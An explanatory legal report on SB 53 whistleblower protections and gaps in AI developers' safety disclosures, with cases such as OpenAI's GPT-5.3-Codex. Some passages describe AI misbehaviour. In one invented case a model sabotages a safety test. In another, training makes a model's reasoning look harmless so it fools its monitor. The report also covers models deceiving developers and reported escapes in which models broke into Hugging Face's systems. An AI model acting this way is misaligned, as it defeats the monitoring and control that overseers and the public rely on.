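# Whistleblower Protections for AI Company Employees as a Check on Safety Disclosures

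## What AI developers must disclose, and what the filings leave out

Whistleblower protections for AI company employees are laws that forbid an AI developer to punish or silence staff who report certain dangers or breaches of law to certain recipients. California and the European Union also have disclosure laws, which require developers of the most powerful AI models to describe how they manage severe risks. Developers write these descriptions themselves, so regulators who read them learn only what the company chose to include about its tests and safeguards. Employees who ran the tests, or saw a release go ahead without them, know what happened. A disclosure gap exists when the safety methods a developer discloses differ from those it uses, whether or not the difference is unlawful. The question is how far reports from protected employees can reveal such gaps.

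The main American law is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, which contains both the disclosure duties and the employee protections. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which begin to apply in January 2027.

### Who must file, and what

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

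The duties concern catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Falls in share value do not count, nor does harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere. The filings therefore don't cover much of what worries AI staff from day to day, such as bias or the handling of personal data.

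The central document is the safety framework (in the statute, a "frontier AI framework"), in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, and the safeguards that follow;
- the review that comes before a release or extensive internal use;
- the use of outside assessors;
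- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- the risks from models that the company uses itself, including a model that gets round the oversight placed on it.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text with a justification. It must also follow the framework. For employees, this is the most important duty because it makes the company's published promises legally binding. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

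| Document | Who owes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Standing document, with a yearly review | Anyone, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones only | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone, on the developer's website |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know |
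| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government |

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs to include little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a means of contact. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may include all this in the system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

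The other two filings, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. SB 53 requires the Office to review the incident reports and, from January 2027, to publish an anonymised annual digest of them. It does not require either step for the internal-use summaries, which therefore reach fewer readers.

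More of the government sees incident reports, but the threshold for filing one is high. A critical safety incident is one of four events: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the deception case can arise before anyone is hurt. A company therefore does not have to file an incident report if it skips a promised evaluation, or runs it badly and releases the model anyway.

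In the European Union, the regulator receives fuller documents than the public does. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* commits them to create, implement and update a safety framework and to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Before putting a model on the market, signatories also send the office a model report covering the model's capabilities, the risk analysis, the safeguards, and how the company has used the model and expects to use it. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of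 the Code of Practice* (2025). In California, by contrast, the public can read the framework on the company's website, but no official automatically receives a fuller version.

### Lawful filings with little in them

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, which leaves the substance to the company. The developer picks its own danger thresholds, and it must describe its approach to using outside assessors but need not use any. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this looseness, treating mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But because the Attorney General can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious company lawyer has reason to prefer wording that no conduct could clearly violate.

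*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their danger thresholds. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI-driven research as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, over the rates of 2020 to 2024; a later version refers only to "historical rates". xAI's deployment criterion required its models' dishonesty rate on a test called MASK to stay below one in two. The June 2026 version replaced this with a qualitative standard for acceptable risk. Neither change proves a legal motive, but an employee would find it harder to show a breach of the later wording.

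The filings also leave out detail because they are summaries. The transparency report summarises the risk assessments, and the quarterly filing summarises whatever assessments the company has made of its internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a developer must give. A compliant summary could omit items on their own list, such as how long models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Outsiders also have the least information about internal use, because thousands of people can probe a model once a company releases it, but a model that stays inside the company gets no such scrutiny.

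A developer may also redact parts of its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the redaction rule doesn't require it to give that text to anyone in the meantime.

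Companies had reserved similar freedoms before the law existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which says that public disclosures about test results and safeguards "may be redacted or summarized where necessary". The same framework allows OpenAI employees to request a summary of the test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive material. At least on paper, then, employees who never worked on a test can compare what the company found with what it published.

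When a company revises its framework, a reader who knows only the current version cannot tell what the company used to promise. Zhu tracked 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked whether the developer's own account of each revision would alert a reader to each material change. In the eight pairs that came with an account, it would not have done so for 252 of 392 changes (64 per cent). For about half of those 252, the account mentioned the general class of commitment that had changed but not the direction or substance of the change; for the rest, it gave no pointer at all. Across all twelve pairs, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework's binding text. Developers' accounts also failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings (70 against 52 per cent).

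These figures need some care because AI models assisted with the coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no second human coded the material independently. Zhu also draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions. The legal point does not depend on the exact percentages. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but the developer can explain why the framework changed without listing what changed. Even a list of changes may be hard to check. Anthropic's compliance framework includes a log of four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework.

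An outsider who saved earlier versions can still find such changes by comparing the texts, but the comparison cannot show whether the company ran the evaluation it promised in both versions.

California already has a similar disclosure law for training data, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about the data they used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the first responses. OpenAI posted a short document with high-level descriptions, including a statement that it also uses synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement to cover all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Readers still knew little about the data after these filings. Safety filings could also reveal little, though they may be more informative because a large developer must report assessment results and follow what it publishes.

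These gaps don't mean that the filings are dishonest, and Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. Regulators can hold a published framework against a company if its safety claims later prove incomplete or untrue, and a separate provision of SB 53 bans materially false statements. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also each voluntarily gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. But regulators can act on an incomplete or untrue claim only if someone discovers the problem, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no external party can check. For most filings, the people who could discover such a problem work for the developer.

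### Why ordinary whistleblower law served AI staff poorly

Whistleblowing is the disclosure, usually by an employee, of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. The law usually forbids retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, against a person who discloses the right kind of information to the right recipient. The United States has no single whistleblowing statute. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector workers depend on laws tied to particular forms of wrongdoing and on state laws, most of which protect only reports of illegality. California's general rule, which predates SB 53, follows that model by protecting employees who have reasonable cause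 to believe that their information discloses a violation of law.

That model suits cases like a factory dumping waste in breach of its permit. It fitted AI companies badly because, until recently, the law required almost nothing of them in managing catastrophic risk. They had written their safety frameworks voluntarily, and in most states the law did not protect employees who reported that management had ignored one.

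Contracts also discouraged employees from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of his vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues stress that publicity made the company change course and that the law offered little protection. The episode also shows that such agreements can silence employees without a lawsuit or dismissal, because employees risk losing money if they speak, and outsiders cannot count those who stay silent to keep it.

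In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Trust but verify

Three months later Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI, and their report shaped SB 53. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should rely on developers to explain their models' risks and safeguards, because developers know their models best, but it should also make sure that others can check those explanations independently. The report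 lists protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers as ways to support these checks.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency alone is insufficient, partly on the basis of historical cases. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company described climate projections as speculative. In both industries, the firms held the best evidence and had a financial reason to obscure it. These cases support outside verification in general better than they support whistleblower protection in particular. By their account, litigation forced out the tobacco evidence, after decades of damage to public health.

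The argument about employees rests more on how AI companies release information. Nearly everything outsiders know about a developer's practices is something the developer chose or was required to disclose, and staff are one of the few other sources. Bommasani and colleagues also identified the weakness that the open letter had complained of, that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. They therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps any made in good faith. They did not endorse a particular bill, and they left open whether contractors should have the same protection as employees.

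The report appeared on 17 June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned his bill, SB 53, into a disclosure law for the largest companies. The press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the "trust, but verify" approach. One of the report's eight principles had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The California Legislature's finding in SB 53 repeats the phrase but omits third-party evaluations from the list. Under the operative sections, a large developer must report how far outside evaluators took part but need not invite any.

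Verification therefore depends more on employees than the report had proposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers of the California report, describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement must depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The text of the statute supports ARI's objection, because no section provides for routine inspection. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further bills, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit,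 as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

SB 53 partly fixed the defect that the open letter and the report had both identified. A large developer now violates state law if it releases a model without the review its framework promises, so even California's older whistleblower rule covers an employee who reports the omission to the right recipient. But the fix is limited to the developer's own commitments, so skipping a test that the framework never promised does not breach it, however important staff believe the test to be.

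## Telling a reportable gap from a permitted omission

An employee who notices that a company's practice doesn't match its filing has to work out what the company said, what it did, and which duty, if any, the difference breaches. Staff are usually well placed to learn the first two, but the third is a legal question. Many real differences breach no duty, because SB 53 mostly holds developers to what they have chosen to write down.

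California protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their report discloses a violation, even if that belief is mistaken. But an employee who can't name a duty the company might have broken will struggle to show reasonable cause.

### The duties that a gap can breach

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main disclosure rules, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. A company that publishes a framework but assigns no one to apply it has arguably failed to implement it, whatever happens with any particular model. If the company applies the framework but skips a promised step, it has failed to comply.

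The section also contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements. The first prohibits every frontier developer from making such statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. The second prohibits large frontier developers from making them about how they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The text doesn't limit either ban to official filings, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate them. Because the bans include misleading statements, they can also cover a claim that is literally true, such as when a company says its model passed nine tests without disclosing that it ran ten.

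Both bans exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith, provided it was also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who ignores two emails correcting a figure and then sincerely repeats the wrong one has acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably. So for an employee, a record of who warned whom before publication can matter as much as proof that the statement was wrong.

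The exception covers only statements. It does not excuse a developer for failing to follow its framework, even if the developer sincerely thought it was complying.

A smaller frontier developer that misstates its models' catastrophic risks breaks the law, and its employees can report it. But it faces no civil penalty, because section 22757.15 applies those only to large frontier developers. Outsiders cannot always tell which companies count as large, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used in training. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a research institute on AI law, counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in late January 2026.

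### Five kinds of disclosure gap

| Kind of gap | What happened | Does it violate SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The developer described a catastrophic risk, its management of the risk, or its compliance in a materially false or misleading way | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Broken commitment | The framework promised a definite step and the developer did not take it | Yes, for a large developer, even if it acted in good faith |
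| Missing required item | The developer left out a document, or part of one, that the law requires | Yes |
| Vague commitment loosely met | The framework promised "appropriate" or "feasible" measures and the developer did little | Usually not |
| Method never mentioned | The developer used a practice about which it had published nothing | Not in itself |

LawAI agrees with the "yes" answers. It reads the statute as allowing employees to report misleading statements, failures to comply with a framework, transparency reports that lack required information, and framework changes that the company never justified. It adds that SB 53 for the first time lets employees correct what their companies publish about their frameworks, though only by telling the authorities.

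A missing item is easy to spot when the law requires something specific, such as the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Gaps in the framework itself are harder to identify. A framework that omits one of its ten required topics is plainly deficient, but covering the topic in a single bland sentence may be lawful. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed how detailed frameworks should be as one of California's open design choices. The transparency report has a related weakness, because a large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, and a framework that calls for few assessments leaves little to summarise.

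Some safety commitments apply only if the company decides that a condition has been met. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, offers independent testing of a model's dangerous capabilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, by distinguishing what the policy's wording requires from what it allows. An outsider can't show that a company broke a commitment like this, but an employee sometimes could, if an internal memo records that the safety group deemed the testing warranted and that an evaluator was available.

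Google's handling of an update to its Gemini 3 Deep Think model shows how much discretion such wording leaves. Google had committed to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the February 2026 update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing ones applied, and later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Staff would know whether the additional evaluations took place before the launch and what they covered.

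A company can commit a violation by not mentioning a method if the omission makes another statement misleading. Otherwise, California treats the omission as permitted. The EU defines a breach more broadly, and its definition can include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording.

The less a filing commits to, the less an employee can report as a breach. xAI's old limit on dishonesty shows how a number helps. Gallagher writes that a week after adopting a limit of 50 per cent, xAI released a coding model that lied on 71.9 per cent of the test. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but under the same wording today, an employee could report the two figures and leave xAI to argue for its exemption. If xAI had promised only to keep risk "acceptable", the employee would first have to prove what "acceptable" means.

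Companies can also keep their detailed promises outside the document that binds them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who argues the Midas Project's side, describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An Anthropic employee who sees the company depart from the voluntary policy therefore can't assume that it has broken its SB 53 framework. But the ban on false statements covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk, so if a company falsely claims in public that it followed its voluntary policy, the claim may be unlawful even though the departure was not.

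### Four invented cases

The following cases are invented. In each, the company is a large frontier developer.

The company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new frontier model can help with biological weapons before the model is released. When the laboratory runs late and a competitor launches, management releases the model without waiting for the results. The laboratory finishes three weeks later and finds nothing alarming. In its transparency report, the company truthfully states that no outside evaluator took part before release.

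The company has broken a commitment, even though nobody made a false statement, the company was candid and the result was reassuring. To show this, an employee needs only the framework, the release date and the laboratory's schedule. Because a developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, management might argue that it had dropped the promise before the release, but an employee who relied on the version on the website would still have a good argument for reasonable cause. If the promise had applied only "where feasible", the company could say that the delay made testing infeasible, and the employee's report would be much weaker.

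A team runs a test ten times to see whether a model will sabotage a safety experiment. The model sabotages it in three runs. The team discards those three, citing a software fault, and the company reports that the model passed.

Whether the omission is reportable depends partly on why the team discarded the runs. Researchers routinely discard runs that crashed, and if these did, the statement was probably reasonable and in good faith. It is harder to defend if the team wrote the exclusion rule after seeing the results, or if the same fault affected the seven runs it kept. The employee should also ask whether the exclusion was material, which depends on how the company scores the test. In some of OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises, one success in 16 attempts counts as showing the capability. Under a rule like that, a single discarded run could reverse the finding. The best evidence would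 be the complete logs and the date of the exclusion rule.

A system card describes a monitor that blocks dangerous biology requests "for all users". But the company has switched it off for a group of large business customers, who complained that it slowed the model down.

If the monitor was already off when the company published the card, the statement was false, and probably material if the customers could obtain dangerous help. If the company switched it off a month later, the card was true when published, and SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct a statement that has gone out of date. The employee would then check whether the company promised in its framework to keep the monitor running, or repeated the claim after switching it off. A company may give vetted researchers wider access and disclose that it does so, and it may redact some details for security reasons, but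 neither practice justifies an unqualified claim that the monitor covers everyone.

**An unmentioned training method.** Engineers start rewarding a model for reasoning text that looks harmless to the monitor reading it. The model learns to write harmless-looking text regardless of what it goes on to do, so the monitor catches less. The company's framework doesn't mention this training method and commits the company only to using "a range of monitoring techniques", which it still uses.

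The company has made no false statement, broken no definite promise, and included every required item. The disclosure rules therefore permit the omission, even though this may be the most dangerous of the four cases.

SB 53 also lets covered employees report activities that put public health or safety in specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, even without a violation. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers' practice could qualify, but the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the risk is foreseeable and material, that a single incident could reach the statute's threshold for casualties or property damage, and that the incident would involve conduct on the statute's list, such as a model evading its developer's control. A general belief that weaker monitoring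 is bad for safety would probably fall short, because the danger must be specific and substantial. The case would be far stronger if tests showed that the retrained model hid sabotage from the monitor and the company was about to let it operate software that controls a power grid.

LawAI calls the catastrophic-risk standard high and difficult to calculate, and worries that it will deter people from reporting. It also notes that deaths spread over many separate events might not count, because the law requires a single incident. The definition in this part of the law does favour the employee in one way, by covering any foundation model made by a frontier developer. The risk can therefore come from a model trained with too little computing power to fall under the disclosure rules.

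### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a broken commitment under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first launch it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive proof that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

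The Midas Project alleged that the rating triggered safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risks of each capability level in one column and the required safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning protection against the model acting against the company's interests while staff use it widely. That entry sets no further condition, but the risk column describes a model getting round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

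OpenAI based its defence on that phrase. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

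OpenAI's reading has some support. Another table in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area, which suggests that the drafters had this combination in mind. Before the dispute, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave much the same reading of the clause as the Midas Project later did, but qualified it with "probably".

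The plain wording favours the Midas Project, though. A condition in the description of a risk does not obviously limit a requirement in the next column. The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI could make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. That implies OpenAI would make this claim in a safeguards report, where its safety group could examine it, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same view.

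Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for this and relied on substitutes. The card's evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the problems in one outside test of multi-stage cyber operations, but OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours. OpenAI had assumed High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but it did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

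Whether this was a broken commitment therefore depends first on what the clause meant. A false-statement claim would be harder to make. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead someone who read no further. But it conceded later in the card that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use was not adequate for a safeguards report on those risks.

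That concession also explains how The Midas Project could find the gap without a leak, by comparing the system card with the framework, both of which OpenAI had published. An insider could have added what the documents leave out: what the proxy tests showed, how firmly the experts agreed, and whether anyone had read the clause OpenAI's way before the model was ready to ship. If staff had planned for months to install the safeguards and adopted the narrower reading only in the final week, the claim that the clause was ambiguous would look much weaker.

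California's Attorney General gave no view. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI transparency, but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### What happened afterwards

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its SB 53 framework. Its second tier of cyber risk repeats much of the old definition of High capability but omits the requirement at the centre of the dispute. The company instead commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The Preparedness Framework stays in use, and OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when it announced the new document. But if the GPT-5.3-Codex events happened again, an employee who saw them would now have trouble finding a definite commitment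 that the company had broken.

The question of autonomy arose again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) that the model clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident is evidence that the missing safeguards were more than a technicality. However, it involved later models, so it does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

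In September the Midas Project made a new allegation, this time under the new framework. It said OpenAI had published no risk tiers and no assessment of loss of control for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to the findings it shares in its system cards.

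The published documents cannot show which kind of gap this is. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of these models and left out the results, its transparency reports lack a required item. If it never made the assessment, it may have broken a commitment, since its framework says it estimates the severity and probability of this risk. OpenAI could reply that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". Staff who worked on the releases would know whether the assessments exist.

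The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, after a formal investigation and a subpoena that *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced in September. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges a gap between OpenAI's stated and actual safety practice, claiming that the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had already got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

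## Who is protected in California, and where they can report

Staff who worked on OpenAI's releases could settle much of the dispute over its filings if they could speak without losing their jobs. Whether they are protected depends on two sections of California's Labor Code. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower rule, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law, which since January 2026 includes a breach of SB 53. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, protects only covered employees, but it also lets them report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken.

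| Route | Who qualifies | Subject | Belief required | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Any employee | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | Reasonable cause to believe | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body holding an inquiry; a person with authority over the employee; an employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation |
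| Section 1107.1, for violations | Covered employees of a frontier developer | A violation of SB 53's disclosure rules | Reasonable cause to believe | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue |
| Section 1107.1, for dangers | Covered employees of a frontier developer | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not it breaks a law | Reasonable cause to believe | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue |
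| Internal channel under section 1107.1 | Covered employees of a large frontier developer | A violation or a danger, as above | Good faith | The developer, anonymously |

The general rule is enough for most reportable disclosure gaps. An employee who learns that the company skipped a promised test, or misstated its result, can report that as a violation even if they are not on a safety team. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves this right for employees outside the covered group. METR's summary of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026, describes both routes. Covered status matters most for dangerous practices that the company never promised to avoid, such as training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning.

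The general rule is also broader in other ways, according to the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). It applies even when disclosing the information is part of the employee's job, as it is for people employed to report failed tests. An employer may not punish someone because it suspects they have reported or expects them to. It also may not punish someone for refusing to take part in a violation, so an engineer could refuse to help write a transparency report that would break the law. Employees are also protected from retaliation for a relative's protected report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, since both spouses often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. The general rule fills that gap for reports of violations, but not for reports of dangers that break no law.

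Section 1107.1 is a safer route than section 1102.5 for disclosures that may include trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, but section 1107.1 has no such exception. Companies may regard the details of their tests and safeguards as trade secrets, so an employee who hands over complete evaluation logs could face a dispute over whether section 1102.5 still applies.

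SB 53 also covers contracts, whereas section 1102.5 mentions only rules, regulations and policies. A frontier developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report under either section. This bars the use of confidentiality agreements to block such reports, which was one of the complaints in the 2024 open letter. It doesn't cover the promise that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to make, insofar as that promise concerned public criticism, which neither section protects. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, points out that SB 53 does not mention companies taking back equity. An employee who lost shares because of a protected report could still argue that the loss was retaliation.

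### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code has its own definition of a critical safety incident, slightly wider than the one that determines which incidents companies must report. Like the definition of catastrophic risk in the same part of the law, it covers models below the computing threshold for a frontier model. It also includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes only damage to, or loss of, property, whereas companies must report such access only if it results in death or bodily injury.

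According to LawAI, the property clause could make the definition broad. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk that an intruder will steal the weights. If that is enough, a substantial share of a developer's staff could qualify. On a narrower reading, only the safety team would qualify, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI leans towards the broader reading and expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but thinks a court may have to decide.

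The text supports both a broad and a narrow reading of "covered employee". The California Legislature directed that SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours the broad reading. But section 1107.1 also refers to employees who are not covered employees, so the definition must exclude some employees. The word "responsible" suggests that dealing with these risks must be part of the person's work, and that seeing something alarming by chance isn't enough. A security engineer who guards model weights therefore has a good claim to be covered, while a recruiter has almost none. The hardest cases are engineers who build and train models but have no formal safety role.

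Being a covered employee doesn't widen the range of subjects an employee may report. Suppose a security engineer fears that a thief will copy an older model's weights, costing the company $10 million. The engineer may be a covered employee because they guard those weights, but the feared loss is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The engineer could still report the security weakness if it meant the company was breaking the security commitments in its framework.

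A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a skipped test as soon as the company has broken its promise. The list of critical safety incidents only helps define who is covered, but some critics have read it as a list of harms that must happen before an employee can speak. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem has already caused injury or death or they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison table marks reports before harm as "Not protected". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that concerns should not have to "result in these dramatic occurrences" before employees can raise them.

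A frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights. Summaries that describe a duty to notify all staff match an earlier version of the bill. The developer can display a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and obtain an acknowledgement. The written option could help an employee whose status is in doubt, because a signed acknowledgement is good evidence that the company regarded them as covered. A missing notice is much weaker evidence that an employee isn't covered, since the company may have defined the group too narrowly.

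### How the rules apply to five people

A safety evaluator who tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon is a covered employee under any reasonable reading. If the company releases a model without running a test it promised, the evaluator can report the violation to the Attorney General or any other government agency. If the company runs every promised test but ignores a result that shows a specific and substantial danger, the evaluator can report that too, though to fewer recipients.

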